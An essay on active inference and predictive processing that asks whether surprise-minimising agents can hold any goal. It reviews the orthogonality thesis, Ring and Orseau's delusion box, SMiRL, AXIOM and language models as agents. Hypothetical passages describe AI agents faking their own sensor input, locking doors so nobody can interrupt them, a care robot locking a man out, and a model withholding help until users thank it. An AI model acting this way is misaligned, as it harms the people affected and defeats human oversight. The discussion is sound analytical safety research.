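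Junker and colleagues discuss simulations from 2021 in which agents learn to prefer whatever they have observed most often. Agents that met obstacles more often than their goal came to seek out the obstacles. Junker and colleagues compare this to a visitor who orders at random in a village with one restaurant, notices that he has had spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, and eats it for the rest of his life. But real people can tell after one bite that they dislike something.

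Junker and colleagues conclude that predictive-processing theorists must choose between positing only one kind of state and explaining all of motivation. This conclusion depends on the free energy principle permitting desires. They think it does if the principle is only that persisting systems behave as if they minimise free energy, since such systems could do this by having desires.

Others still hope to avoid the choice. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, find promise in the idea that some predictions take priority over others, and *Born to Act* similarly treats desire as a form of active inference. Priority could explain how a prediction moves someone to act. But such an account also needs to explain why a sober evening has priority for a woman who doesn't expect one, without appealing to the fact that she wants it.

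### Where an agent's ends would come from

If desires are precise predictions, an agent's ends come from whatever makes predictions precise. Van de Cruys and colleagues list several sources. Some bodily expectations are precise from birth, habits become precise through repetition, and children adopt expectations from parents and peers. People also take up goals when they are reducing error faster than they expected. On this view, people often learn what they value by observing what they do, which is close to Velleman's idea that a self-conception can shape conduct. But repetition also makes regretted habits precise, so the theory has to explain how someone can aim to break one.

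If the predictions that move people are separate from their conscious forecasts, their ends may lie in expectations they can't directly consult. The woman might discover that she is set on staying sober only by noticing that she has left her bank card at home. Her understanding of herself would then describe her ends without helping to set them. This would weaken the link with Velleman, who thinks that people's understanding of themselves helps determine what they do.

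If desires are separate states, minimising prediction error doesn't determine what an agent wants. Junker and colleagues suggest treating preferred outcomes as a placeholder for some mechanism of learning what is valuable, which theorists would still have to specify and might borrow from reinforcement learning. Velleman could accept this without revising his view, but it would be a serious problem for the more ambitious predictive-processing theorists, who could no longer derive what an agent wants from its tendency to keep its predictions true.

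## Whether minimising surprise rules out any goals

Simple arithmetic suggests that an active-inference agent could have nearly any goal, if its preferences don't simply follow its experience. This matters for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If agents that minimise surprise could have only a few goals, they would be a large exception to the thesis.

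### Turning rewards into expectations

Imagine a machine whose day can end in three ways: it has made paperclips, it has planted a garden, or it has done nothing. Its designer gives these outcomes rewards of 5, 1 and 0. She can turn the rewards into prior preferences with the formula

p(o) = exp(βr(o)) / Z

r(o) is the reward for outcome o, and β is a positive number that sets how strongly the machine prefers higher rewards. Z is the sum of exp(βr(o)) over all outcomes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. If β is 1, Z is 148.4 + 2.7 + 1, or 152.1.

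| Outcome | Reward | Probability | Surprisal (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | 5 | 0.976 | 0.02 |
| Garden | 1 | 0.018 | 4.02 |
| Idling | 0 | 0.007 | 5.02 |

Taking logarithms gives surprisal = ln Z − βr(o). When β is 1, outcomes differ in surprisal by as much as they differ in reward, and the most rewarded outcome is the least surprising. The same holds for risky plans. A plan with an even chance of paperclips or idling has an average reward of 2.5 and an average surprisal of 2.52 nats, so it beats the garden on both measures. If the designer swapped the 5 and the 1, the agent would pursue gardening just as strongly as it now pursues paperclips.

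Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026) give a general version of this argument in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*. Maximising expected reward is equivalent to minimising the average length of a description of what happens, using a code that gives shorter descriptions to more rewarded outcomes.

They also discuss a transformation, from Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, that moves part of a desire into a belief without changing any choice. Suppose one machine gives the risky plan a 50% chance of producing paperclips, and values paperclips at 5, the garden at 1 and failure at 0. Another gives the plan an 86% chance and values the same outcomes at 0.83, 0.5 and 0. Both prefer the plan to the garden. If the second machine's other beliefs differ from the first's in the same systematic way, the two will agree about every other plan too. So an agent's choices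 alone don't determine how much of its goal lies in what it expects and how much in what it wants.

The formula does fail when the goal is to have as much of something as possible and there is no upper limit on the amount. If a machine's goal were to maximise the number of paperclips, for example, its preferences would have to make two paperclips more probable than one, three more probable than two, and so on forever. No probability distribution can do this, because the probabilities would add up to more than 1. But any upper limit solves the problem, even one as high as the number of atoms in the galaxy.

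It isn't surprising that the formula works for so many goals. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021) point out in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control* that Bayesian inference has no goals of its own. It computes what to believe from a model and data, so anyone who wants an agent to pursue a goal has to add it.

### What the equivalence results prove

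The arithmetic applies to an agent that minimises average surprisal under its preferences. Active-inference agents instead choose plans by expected free energy, which also takes uncertainty into account. In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) prove that, as β grows without limit, every sequence of actions that minimises expected free energy still maximises expected reward. If several sequences tie for the highest reward, the agent chooses one that leaves its future states most uncertain.

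The proof assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, and that the agent plans a finite number of steps ahead. It also assumes that the agent already knows how its actions change the world and which states are rewarding. If the agent can't observe the state of the world directly, the proof requires it to infer that state exactly, whereas real agents usually have to approximate.

This result applies to fixed sequences of actions, which, as in the T-shaped maze, don't depend on what the agent learns on the way. Suppose the machine can order a crate that contains either wire or sheet metal, each of which needs a different tool. The right tool earns a reward of 5, and the wrong one earns nothing. The machine could instead accept a guaranteed reward of 3. The plan "order the crate, then use the wire tool" has an average reward of 2.5, so a planner that compares fixed sequences takes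 the 3. A better planner takes into account that it can look in the crate before choosing a tool, so it orders the crate.

Da Costa and colleagues show that the standard version of active inference is guaranteed to choose optimally only when it plans one step ahead. A later version, sophisticated inference, is guaranteed to do so over any finite number of steps. It reasons backwards from the last decision, as someone who wants to be at the grocery store works out that she has to drive there, and so must first put her shoes on. The standard version's weakness limits how well an agent pursues its goals but doesn't rule out any goals.

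Rewards in these proofs depend only on the state of the world, but they could still capture goals about how the agent achieves something, such as making paperclips without lying to anyone. Da Costa and colleagues note that one can redefine the states to include the previous state and action. Repeating this would let a state record as much of the agent's history as the goal requires.

*On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) compares active inference with control as inference, a method from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn to maximise reward. A control-as-inference agent has an accurate model of the world and an extra variable for whether it is acting optimally. It assumes that it will act optimally and infers which actions that would involve. An active-inference agent has no such variable,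 and its model is biased towards the observations it prefers. The two methods have exactly the same objective if the bias is in the part of the model that describes how states produce observations and the control-as-inference agent can observe the state directly. In the usual form of active inference, the agent also seeks information for its own sake.

Beren Millidge, who worked on both comparisons, later concluded in a blog post, *A Retrospective on Active Inference* (2024), that active inference is "essentially isomorphic to RL" (reinforcement learning). He also reports that he couldn't derive expected free energy from a standard Bayesian treatment of action, and that existing derivations were either wrong or largely circular. If he is right, the extra terms in expected free energy are design choices, and a designer who dislikes their effect on a machine's goals can leave them out.

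### Matching a distribution instead of maximising

One of those terms slightly favours varied outcomes. If the agent can observe the state of the world directly, its expected free energy is the average surprisal of the outcomes minus their entropy. To minimise this, the agent has to match its outcomes to its preferred distribution rather than always aim for the most likely one. At β = 1, the machine would ideally make paperclips with a probability of 97.6% and plant a garden about one day in 56. Making paperclips every day would raise its expected free energy only slightly, from zero to 0.02 nats.

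Millidge and colleagues suggest that people sometimes behave like this. When one option wins 90% of the time and another wins 10%, people often choose the worse option about a tenth of the time. They then win 82% of trials, instead of the 90% they would win by always choosing the better option. Millidge and colleagues argue that this may not be simple irrationality, because the extra exploration could help in a world that keeps changing.

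The machine's taste for variety shrinks quickly as β rises:

| β | Paperclips | Garden | Idling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 43.9% | 29.4% | 26.6% |
| 1 | 97.6% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 99.999% | 0.0006% | 0.00003% |

The entropy of three outcomes can't exceed ln 3, or 1.10 nats, so variety can never outweigh a difference in average reward of more than 1.10/β. Matching therefore doesn't exclude the goal of making paperclips, but the designer has to choose a high enough β when she writes the goal down.

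Matching allows some goals that maximising doesn't. A machine that maximises expected reward never strictly prefers a lottery between two outcomes to the certainty of the better one, but a matching machine can. This may not be an advantage. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) questions whether it is wise to formulate preferences as a desired distribution, since control as inference works without one.

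### The value of information

When an agent can't observe the world directly, the preference for varied observations becomes a preference for informative ones. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, shows that the agent in effect divides the information it expects to gain by β and adds the result to its expected reward. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries at most 0.69 nats of information, so the agent would give up at most 0.69 units of reward to learn it at β = 1, and at most 0.007 at β = 100.

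An agent with weak preferences may therefore neglect its task to gather information, as Wei warns. Curiosity is then a small final goal of its own, but it doesn't exclude other goals, even a goal of staying ignorant. For example, a machine could get a reward of 5 for leaving a particular letter sealed. If the letter only answers a yes-or-no question, the information gained by opening it would be worth at most 0.69, so the machine would leave it sealed.

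Curiosity is also useful as a means. Agents that only maximise reward look for information too if they plan properly, because knowing more usually helps them get more reward. Wei argues that active inference approximates this behaviour. A planner that ignores what it will learn later undervalues information, and a bonus for information partly makes up for this. Wei derives an upper limit on how far each planner falls short of the best possible one, and the limit is lower with the bonus. This supports the argument only modestly, because a lower limit doesn't guarantee a smaller shortfall, and the proof assumes that the designer has made the rewards large enough to outweigh the information bonus.

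### Whether an agent must want to persist

According to Hohwy, a self-organising system exists only by keeping its free energy low, so all such systems might seem to share at least the goal of continuing to exist.

The formula doesn't require this goal. A designer could give the reward of 5 to the outcome "one paperclip made and the machine switched off for good". That outcome would then have the lowest surprisal, 0.02 nats, so the machine would switch itself off as soon as it had made its paperclip.

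This works only if the machine's preferences are about states of the world. Active-inference theorists sometimes define preferences over observations instead, and a machine can't observe anything once it is off. Such a machine couldn't directly prefer that a garden flourish after the machine's own destruction. It could only prefer to see signs that the garden would flourish, and convincing fakes would satisfy that preference equally well. This does restrict final goals, but the restriction comes from the choice to define preferences over observations, and Da Costa and colleagues define them over states.

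The need to persist does rule out some goals. Machines that switch themselves off soon disappear, so most machines still running after a few years will have goals compatible with survival. But many different goals meet that condition. The paperclip maker, the gardener and a machine that counts grains of sand can all keep their batteries charged for decades.

An agent may try to survive without valuing survival for its own sake. Bostrom argues that an agent with almost any long-term goal has reason to stay around, because it can then help to achieve the goal. But its survival is not always necessary for this. A software agent that can copy itself may have no reason to preserve any particular copy, so long as some agent with the same goals carries on. Bostrom therefore thinks that preserving one's goals is in a sense more fundamental than surviving.

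Hohwy has another reason to doubt that a machine like this is a proper self-evidencing agent. He says such agents are self-supervised, meaning they perceive, decide and act without labelled training data or other outside guidance, whereas someone else wrote the machine's preferences. But evolution gave animals many of their expectations, and they still guide themselves. The paperclip machine can do the same once its designer has finished.

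### Goals an agent can foresee pursuing

Agents that act on their idea of what they will do may be unable to have goals that they couldn't predict themselves pursuing. This possible limit is reconstructed from Velleman's account of self-knowledge and those in the predictive-processing literature. It clearly allows goals such as counting grains of sand, and it also allows random behaviour. For example, a machine might want to toss a coin each morning to decide between red and blue paperclips. It could predict that it would toss the coin, and its uncertainty about the colour would add only 0.69 nats of surprise a day.

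Only goals about the agent's own predictions seriously conflict with minimising surprise. Suppose a machine can make red or blue and wants to make whichever colour it considers less likely. If it predicts red, it will make blue, and vice versa, so no firm prediction can come true. The machine can have this goal and act on it, but it can't know in advance what it will do. This limit affects about as few goals as the limit illustrated by Bostrom's example of a mind that urgently wants to be stupid.

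If predictability favours any goals, it favours simple ones, so it doesn't reduce the worry that an AI might try to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build a machine whose goal is to count grains of sand than one with humanlike values.

Velleman's requirement that an agent make sense to itself is more demanding than predictability, but his account of value suggests that a paperclip machine could meet it. Velleman holds that something is valuable if it makes sense to value it. A joke is funny if it makes sense to laugh at it, which depends on what else makes a person laugh, wince or gag. A disgusting joke is less funny because disgust dampens laughter. A person's responses therefore limit one another. A machine whose only response is to want paperclips has no other response to dampen that desire, so paperclips would be as desirable by its standards as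 good jokes are funny by ours.

### Ethics and the need for company

Hohwy considers whether a theory so focused on the self makes agents egotistical. He denies that value and ethics can arise from self-evidencing alone, but he gives them a place in his theory and emphasises the role of democratic discourse. The paperclip machine could take part in such discourse and would learn what people want and how they are likely to vote. This would improve its predictions, but it would change the machine's goals only if its preferences were open to revision through such discourse.

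Velleman compares a community to a troupe of improvising actors. What makes sense for one actor depends on what the others do, so they need shared scenarios to build on. These scenarios make up their way of life, which he suggests will take on "the shape of a morality" because of what improvising together requires.

The argument clearly works only if the agent deals with others. A machine alone on a beach has nobody to improvise with, and it can make sense to itself without considering anyone else. But if it needs wire from a supplier, it has a reason to be intelligible to him. The two might settle into a routine of orders, deliveries and payments in which each does what the other expects, which is already something like honesty in business.

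But people can understand each other without treating each other decently. A landlord and his tenants may all know that he will raise the rent whenever he can. If this troubles him, it is probably because he also feels shame, likes some of his tenants or wants them to like him. His greed then conflicts with these other motives, and he could make better sense to himself by being fairer. A machine without such motives would have no conflict to resolve. It could even remove every arbitrary difference in how it treats people by treating them all as sources of wire. This follows from Velleman's own theory, because the drive to make sense of oneself is second-order and needs other motives to work on.

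Bostrom describes another way that dealing with others can change an agent's final goals, one that doesn't depend on human motives. An agent that nobody trusts to keep its promises might miss out on good deals. It could then have reason to make promise-keeping a final goal and to let others inspect its goals to check. This requires only that the agent can change its goals, that others can verify the change, and that their cooperation is worth having. A machine powerful enough to take the wire would have less reason to make itself trustworthy.

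### What is left of the orthogonality thesis

The orthogonality thesis still holds, with few exceptions, as a claim about what is possible in principle. An agent that minimises surprise can't prefer ever more of something without limit, and an agent with preferences only over observations can't directly care about what it will never observe. Both exceptions depend on how the designer writes the goal, and she can usually write it another way. An agent whose goal is to defy its own predictions also can't foresee what it will do.

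Da Costa and colleagues' proofs start with an agent that already knows how the world works. They show that minimising surprise adds hardly any obstacles of its own, but not that a machine with a given goal could become intelligent in the first place, so the formula doesn't prove the thesis.

Which goals machines will tend to have is a separate question. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) report in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* that researchers have paid hardly any attention to how to specify the preferences of active-inference agents. These agents generally can't learn what they ought to do, so someone has to decide it in advance. Researchers who test them on standard reinforcement-learning tasks often just treat the task's reward as the agent's preferred observation.

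An agent can also learn its preferences. *Prior Preference Learning from Experts* (2021) proposes inferring them from the behaviour of an expert at the task. An agent that learned from a gardener would tend to prefer gardens, and one that learned from the manager of a paperclip factory would tend to prefer paperclips. Similarly, the agents in the simulations that Junker and colleagues discuss came to prefer whatever they had observed most often. So training can make some goals much more likely than others, but which ones depends on the examples and surroundings the agent learns from.

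Millidge is more hopeful that the Bayesian approach could make machines safer. In *A Retrospective on Active Inference*, he argues that agents pursue badly specified goals to extremes because they have too little uncertainty about those goals, and that better-calibrated uncertainty could prevent this. He also thinks that divergence objectives, which reward an agent for matching a distribution, are a natural way to describe agents that pursue their goals less relentlessly. This may be useful advice, but designers would have to choose to follow it. With β at 0.1, the paperclip machine would ideally spend more than half its days on something else, but its designer could raise β to 3 and have it make paperclips practically every day.

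## What happens when artificial agents are built to minimise surprise

The paperclip machine pursues whichever outcome its designer made most probable. A designer could instead give a machine no preference except for predictable input. Suppose a security robot in a busy warehouse has only this preference. It could drive into a cupboard and stay there, as in the dark-room objection, play its own camera a recording of an empty corridor, or lock the doors so that nobody comes in. All of these would make its input predictable, but locking the doors would disrupt the warehouse staff far more than hiding in a cupboard would.

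### Faking the input

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, considered what idealised agents would do if they could tamper with their own observations. They gave each agent a "delusion box", which runs any program the agent writes and uses it to alter observations before they reach the agent. The four agents want different things:

- The reinforcement-learning agent wants a high reward signal, which is part of what it observes.
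- The goal-seeking agent wants to observe, as soon as possible, that it has reached its goal.
- The prediction-seeking agent wants to predict as many of its future inputs as it can.
- The knowledge-seeking agent wants to learn as much as it can about its environment.

The prediction-seeker programs the box to produce something simple, such as an endless row of zeros, and then predicts everything correctly. Learning to predict the real world would take it far longer. Each mistake rules out at least half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, so it makes roughly −log₂(p) mistakes, where p is the probability it first gave to the truth. If the world is complicated, p might be 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which means about 1,000 mistakes. But if it gave a probability of one in a million to some kind of delusion box existing, it would need only about 20 mistakes to become convinced of this,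 since 2²⁰ is about a million. It could then stop learning about everything else.

The reinforcement-learning agent also tampers, using the box to set its reward to the maximum, but it can keep observing the world while it does so. The prediction-seeker has to block out all real observations, because any of them might surprise it. Only the knowledge-seeker has no lasting use for the box, since it would learn nothing from a sequence it had written itself.

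Active-inference agents partly resemble both the prediction-seeker and the knowledge-seeker, although this comparison is a reconstruction. Because they value information, they have a reason not to use the box, but that reason has little influence if their other preferences are strong. Giving them preferences about the state of the world is a more reliable protection, provided that their models correctly represent the box as changing only what they see.

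Ring and Orseau describe their results as arguments, not theorems. They assume agents that have unlimited computing power and have already explored enough to suspect that the delusion box exists. Still, a much weaker agent would have the same incentive if it cared only about prediction and could reach its own sensors.

The prediction-seeker has a harder task when the environment can rewrite its code. Ring and Orseau imagine that the environment might turn it into a "simpleton" that lets the real world through again. To avoid this, the agent would have to watch for threats, which would lead to prediction errors. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent in a similar position might first find a safe state by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and only then use the box. The warehouse robot could likewise lock the doors before starting the recording, so that nobody could come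 in and switch the recording off.

### Tetris and a haunted house

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, built agents that learn to minimise surprise in video games and simulations. During each episode, meaning one run of a game, a SMiRL agent estimates how probable each state is from the states it has been in so far. Its reward for reaching a state s is

r(s) = ln p(s)

which is the negative of the state's surprisal. The agent's expectations therefore come from its experience, and they start afresh in each episode. The agent also takes its current estimate into account when it acts, so it can learn to do things that will make later states more familiar.

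Berseth and colleagues illustrate this with a robot standing outside in changeable weather. Suppose it has rained on the robot in three of the first ten steps. A dry step would now earn a reward of ln 0.7, or −0.36, and a wet one ln 0.3, or −1.20. If the robot builds a shelter and stays dry for 90 more steps, a dry step will earn ln 0.97, or −0.03. Building the shelter may be surprising, but it increases the total reward if the episode is long enough. However, the robot isn't rewarded for dryness itself. If it built nothing and spent those 90 steps under a gutter that always dripped, a wet step would earn ln 0.93, or −0.07.

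The researchers tested SMiRL on Tetris, on two scenarios from the shooting game Doom in which enemies throw fireballs, and on a simulated humanoid that had to keep its balance. They compared it with two methods that reward agents for finding novelty, and with an "oracle" trained on the game's real objective. After 3,000 rounds of training, SMiRL played Tetris almost perfectly, without dying, and did as well as the oracle. The novelty-seeking agents made increasingly varied patterns of blocks, and their scores got worse. In Doom, SMiRL learned to dodge the fireballs. With SMiRL, the humanoid fell less often at the edge of a cliff, on a treadmill, and on a pedestal while objects flew at it. With the novelty-seeking methods, it learned to jump off the cliff.

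SMiRL learned these skills because its surroundings would have changed if it had done nothing. Tetris pieces fall whatever the player does, and a nearly full board looks unlike the boards from earlier in the game. Clearing rows keeps the board familiar. In a game where little changes on its own, an agent can keep its surprise low without learning to do much.

Berseth and colleagues measured this by comparing the entropy of the states each method reached with the entropy under random play. Negative numbers mean that the states varied less than under random play.

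| Game | Novelty-seeker | SMiRL |
|---|---|---|
| Doom, "DefendTheLine" | −0.3 | −43.1 |
| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 |
| Doom, "TakeCover" | −1.2 | −7.3 |
| Gravitar | 30.8 | −26.5 |
| Berzerk | 17.2 | −2.9 |

In Tetris and Doom, random play already produced so much variety that the novelty-seeker found hardly any more, while SMiRL had a lot of disorder to prevent. In Berzerk, random play was already fairly uneventful, so SMiRL could reduce the entropy only slightly. Gravitar is less clear, since SMiRL also reduced the entropy a lot there, but the novelty-seeker raised it even more. Berseth and colleagues expected SMiRL to do badly at most Atari games, which are usually more like Berzerk in this respect.

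SMiRL also learned to retreat to safety in a game called HauntedHouse, where enemies chase the agent but can't enter a room at the far end of the map. The doors on the way there are in different places each time. The trained agent accepted more surprise while it searched for the doors and then had much less once it was inside. But SMiRL didn't explore enough to discover the room until the researchers added a bonus for exploration, which suggests that an agent may need some curiosity to find its dark room.

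The researchers did not give the SMiRL agents a goal such as clearing rows, but they chose games in which an agent plays well by keeping things familiar. They also chose what the agents could observe, which they say strongly influences behaviour. They could also give an agent a goal directly by adding chosen states to its initial experience. When they did this with a checkerboard pattern in Tetris, the agent tried to build a checkerboard, so an agent that minimises surprise can still have a fairly pointless goal.

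Designers can also use low surprise as one aim among others. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) describes a simulated agent that received a reward for managing energy use plus 0.12 times the SMiRL reward. The designers still decided what the agent was for, and adding the SMiRL reward made energy use steadier than it was with the energy reward alone.

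### Who sets the goals of newer agents

Recent active-inference agents don't rely on whatever their surroundings make familiar. *AXIOM* (2025) describes an agent of the same name, built by the company VERSES, that learns simple video games from pixels. It chooses plans by how many points it expects to win and how much it expects to learn about the game. Its designers compared it with BBF and DreamerV3, two reinforcement-learning systems known for learning from little experience. Each system had 10,000 steps to learn each of ten games. The table gives average total scores for five of the games, including those of a version of AXIOM that places no value on information.

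| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 |

AXIOM had the best average of the three systems in six of the ten games, tied for best in two and came last in Drive and Cross. Removing its curiosity raised its average in eight games, though often by less than the variation between runs. Curiosity had sometimes led it into informative situations where it lost points.

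AXIOM's preferences are just the game's scoring, so if someone reversed the scoring, the agent would presumably try to lose. Its designers also built in assumptions about how objects move and collide, which limit the kinds of world it can model well but not which outcomes in those worlds a designer could reward.

Torresan and colleagues wrote their agents' preferences themselves. The agents had to cross a three-by-three grid from one corner to the opposite one. The choice of target corner was arbitrary, and nothing about active inference favoured it. Only six of the 256 available plans worked. All ten agents given a strong preference for a particular square at each step succeeded in every episode from the eighth onwards. Agents that preferred only the final corner learned more slowly and made more mistakes, but they eventually discovered all six routes. So the way a designer writes a goal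 can affect how much an agent learns about its surroundings.

*Active Inference as the Test-Time Scaling Law for Physical AI Agents* (2026) applies the same approach to physical machines, steering an agent towards preferred states. In all these systems, the goal comes from a preference or score that the designers could have set differently.

### Whether it would control people

People are hard to predict, so a capable machine built to keep its input predictable might try to control them. The full argument is a reconstruction, but several authors have defended parts of it. Roman Leventov argues in *Active Inference as a formalisation of instrumental convergence* (2022) that minimising expected free energy can be equated with instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different final goals to pursue the same means, such as resources. He reasons that, over a long life, agents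 can keep lowering expected free energy by getting better at planning and carrying out plans.

This seems right for many goals, but not all. A machine whose goal is to make one paperclip and then switch itself off also minimises expected free energy, but it needs few resources. *Power-Seeking = Minimising free energy* links prediction and control more closely, by defining the variables an agent controls as those it can fully predict. But an astronomer can predict an eclipse precisely without controlling it.

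Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) comes closer to the worry about people. According to *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)*, the story is about a forecasting system whose makers want only accuracy. The system ends up interfering with the world, partly by nudging it towards predictability.

Suppose a care robot lives with a man who comes home at five, six, seven or eight, with equal probability. His arrival time carries 2 bits of surprisal a day. By reading his calendar, the robot might reduce this to 0.5 bits. If it unlocks the door only at six and he always comes then, the surprisal is zero. Using the calendar would still leave about 180 bits over a year, so a robot built to minimise only surprisal would lock the door. A more capable robot would predict him better and gain less from locking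 him out, but it would still gain something unless it predicted him perfectly.

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, offer some evidence that active inference leads to control. They measure control as empowerment, the greatest amount of information that an agent's choice of action could carry about what it will observe next. In their version of the T-shaped maze, an agent can visit the cue, go left or go right. Left and right lead to cheese or a shock, and the agent can't leave either one. Before it sees the cue, left and right look the same to it, so it effectively has two options and an empowerment of log₂ 2, or 1 bit. After seeing the cue, it can tell all three options apart, and its empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. An agent that wants cheese visits the cue first, so it gains control by gathering information.

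But the result depends on the agent's preferences. Wilson and colleagues note that an agent that preferred to keep seeing the same thing would go straight to one side, where its empowerment would fall to zero. Even the agent that prefers cheese gives up its control once it knows where the cheese is, so control in this maze is useful to the agent only for getting something else.

The natural reply to the argument about people is Friston's reply to the dark-room objection, that an agent can prefer rich and varied surroundings. Suppose the care robot's preferences give each of the four arrival times a probability of 25%, and it has no idea when the man will come today. If it leaves the door alone, the arrival times it predicts match its preferences exactly and its risk is zero. If it lets him in only at six, the risk is 2 bits. An active-inference robot would therefore tend to leave the door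 alone. (A robot that minimised only average surprisal wouldn't care either way, because every arrival time would carry 2 bits.)

This reply works against a robot that would make the man's life monotonous, but it doesn't protect his freedom. The robot could keep the door locked and let him in at an hour it picked at random. His arrival times would be just as varied, and the robot's risk would again be zero. To rule this out, the robot's preferences would have to be about whether the man decides for himself when to come home.

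Experiments have hardly tested this. Berseth and colleagues report that their agents learned to shoot enemies in Doom without any reward for doing so, which is a crude way of removing something unpredictable. But those enemies were attacking the agent, so the result may not carry over to a harmless source of unpredictability, such as a person coming home late.

Wilson and colleagues conclude that as agents gain empowerment, control must shift from constraining them physically to shaping their preferences. Their maze with three options is weak evidence for this, because a wall would still stop an agent with 1.58 bits of empowerment. But the conclusion fits the care robot, whose behaviour towards the man depends almost entirely on its preferences.

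### Language models as active-inference agents

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, describe large language models as unusual active-inference agents. They compare training to perception, because training reduces a model's errors in predicting text. They count the model's outputs as actions, because people publish what it writes and carry out plans it suggests, and some of the results end up in the text that later models learn from. In 2023 this feedback was slow, since developers trained a new generation only about once a year, and each model received little information about the effects of its own outputs.

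Training a model to predict text differs from building an agent that acts to stay predictable. In ordinary training the text already exists, so the model can't reduce its error by changing what it has to predict. If the next word is "mat" and the model gave it a probability of 0.5, the word's surprisal is 1 bit, and training adjusts the model to give "mat" a higher probability next time.

When the model later writes text, it commonly picks each word at random, in proportion to its probability. If eight words each have a probability of 1/8, whichever it picks has a surprisal of 3 bits, and the model is not penalised for it. A model that acted to keep its own text predictable would do better to repeat one word forever, much as an agent that minimises surprise might stay in a dark room.

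Kulveit and Hadshar argue in *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* (2023) that this difference could shrink. Suppose a model comes up with a very good explanation of a formula. People learn it and repeat it in papers and blogs, which become training data for the next model. If that model can produce the same explanation, training will reinforce whatever produces it. A model's predictions could therefore make the world more like what it predicts, and they expect this effect to get stronger as feedback gets faster. They also predict that minimising prediction error will be enough to create a drive to change the world.

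The example supports something weaker than a drive. Kulveit and Hadshar themselves say that the process doesn't require the model to want anything. The process favours explanations that people repeat, whether or not they make the world easier to predict. A popular explanation might start a long argument that the next model predicts very badly. A model would learn to make its input predictable only if training rewarded its earlier outputs for making later text easier to predict. Training on users' replies wouldn't do this by itself, because ordinary next-word training takes each reply as given and only improves how well the model predicts it.

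A commenter on Kulveit and Hadshar's essay argues that a language model already has desires in the active-inference sense. If someone keeps inserting improbable words into its text, it will steer back towards more probable sequences, much as a body returns to 37 °C. But a model trained to predict text does this because the writers it learned from usually return to the subject after an interruption. If they had usually gone on to write nonsense, the model would too, even if that made the rest of the text harder to predict.

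Models also get feedback through reinforcement learning, which Kulveit and colleagues count as a minimal way of closing the loop between action and perception. The model's outputs affect the feedback it receives, but that feedback is a reward, and developers decide what earns it.

Another commenter on the essay proposes using active inference to make such systems safe. Developers would give a model the expectation that everything will turn out well by human values, then let it act to make this come true. The commenter admits that this would still require solving the whole alignment problem, because someone would have to get the expectation right. For example, a model that firmly expected its users to thank it could fulfil that expectation by helping them or by refusing to continue until they thanked it.
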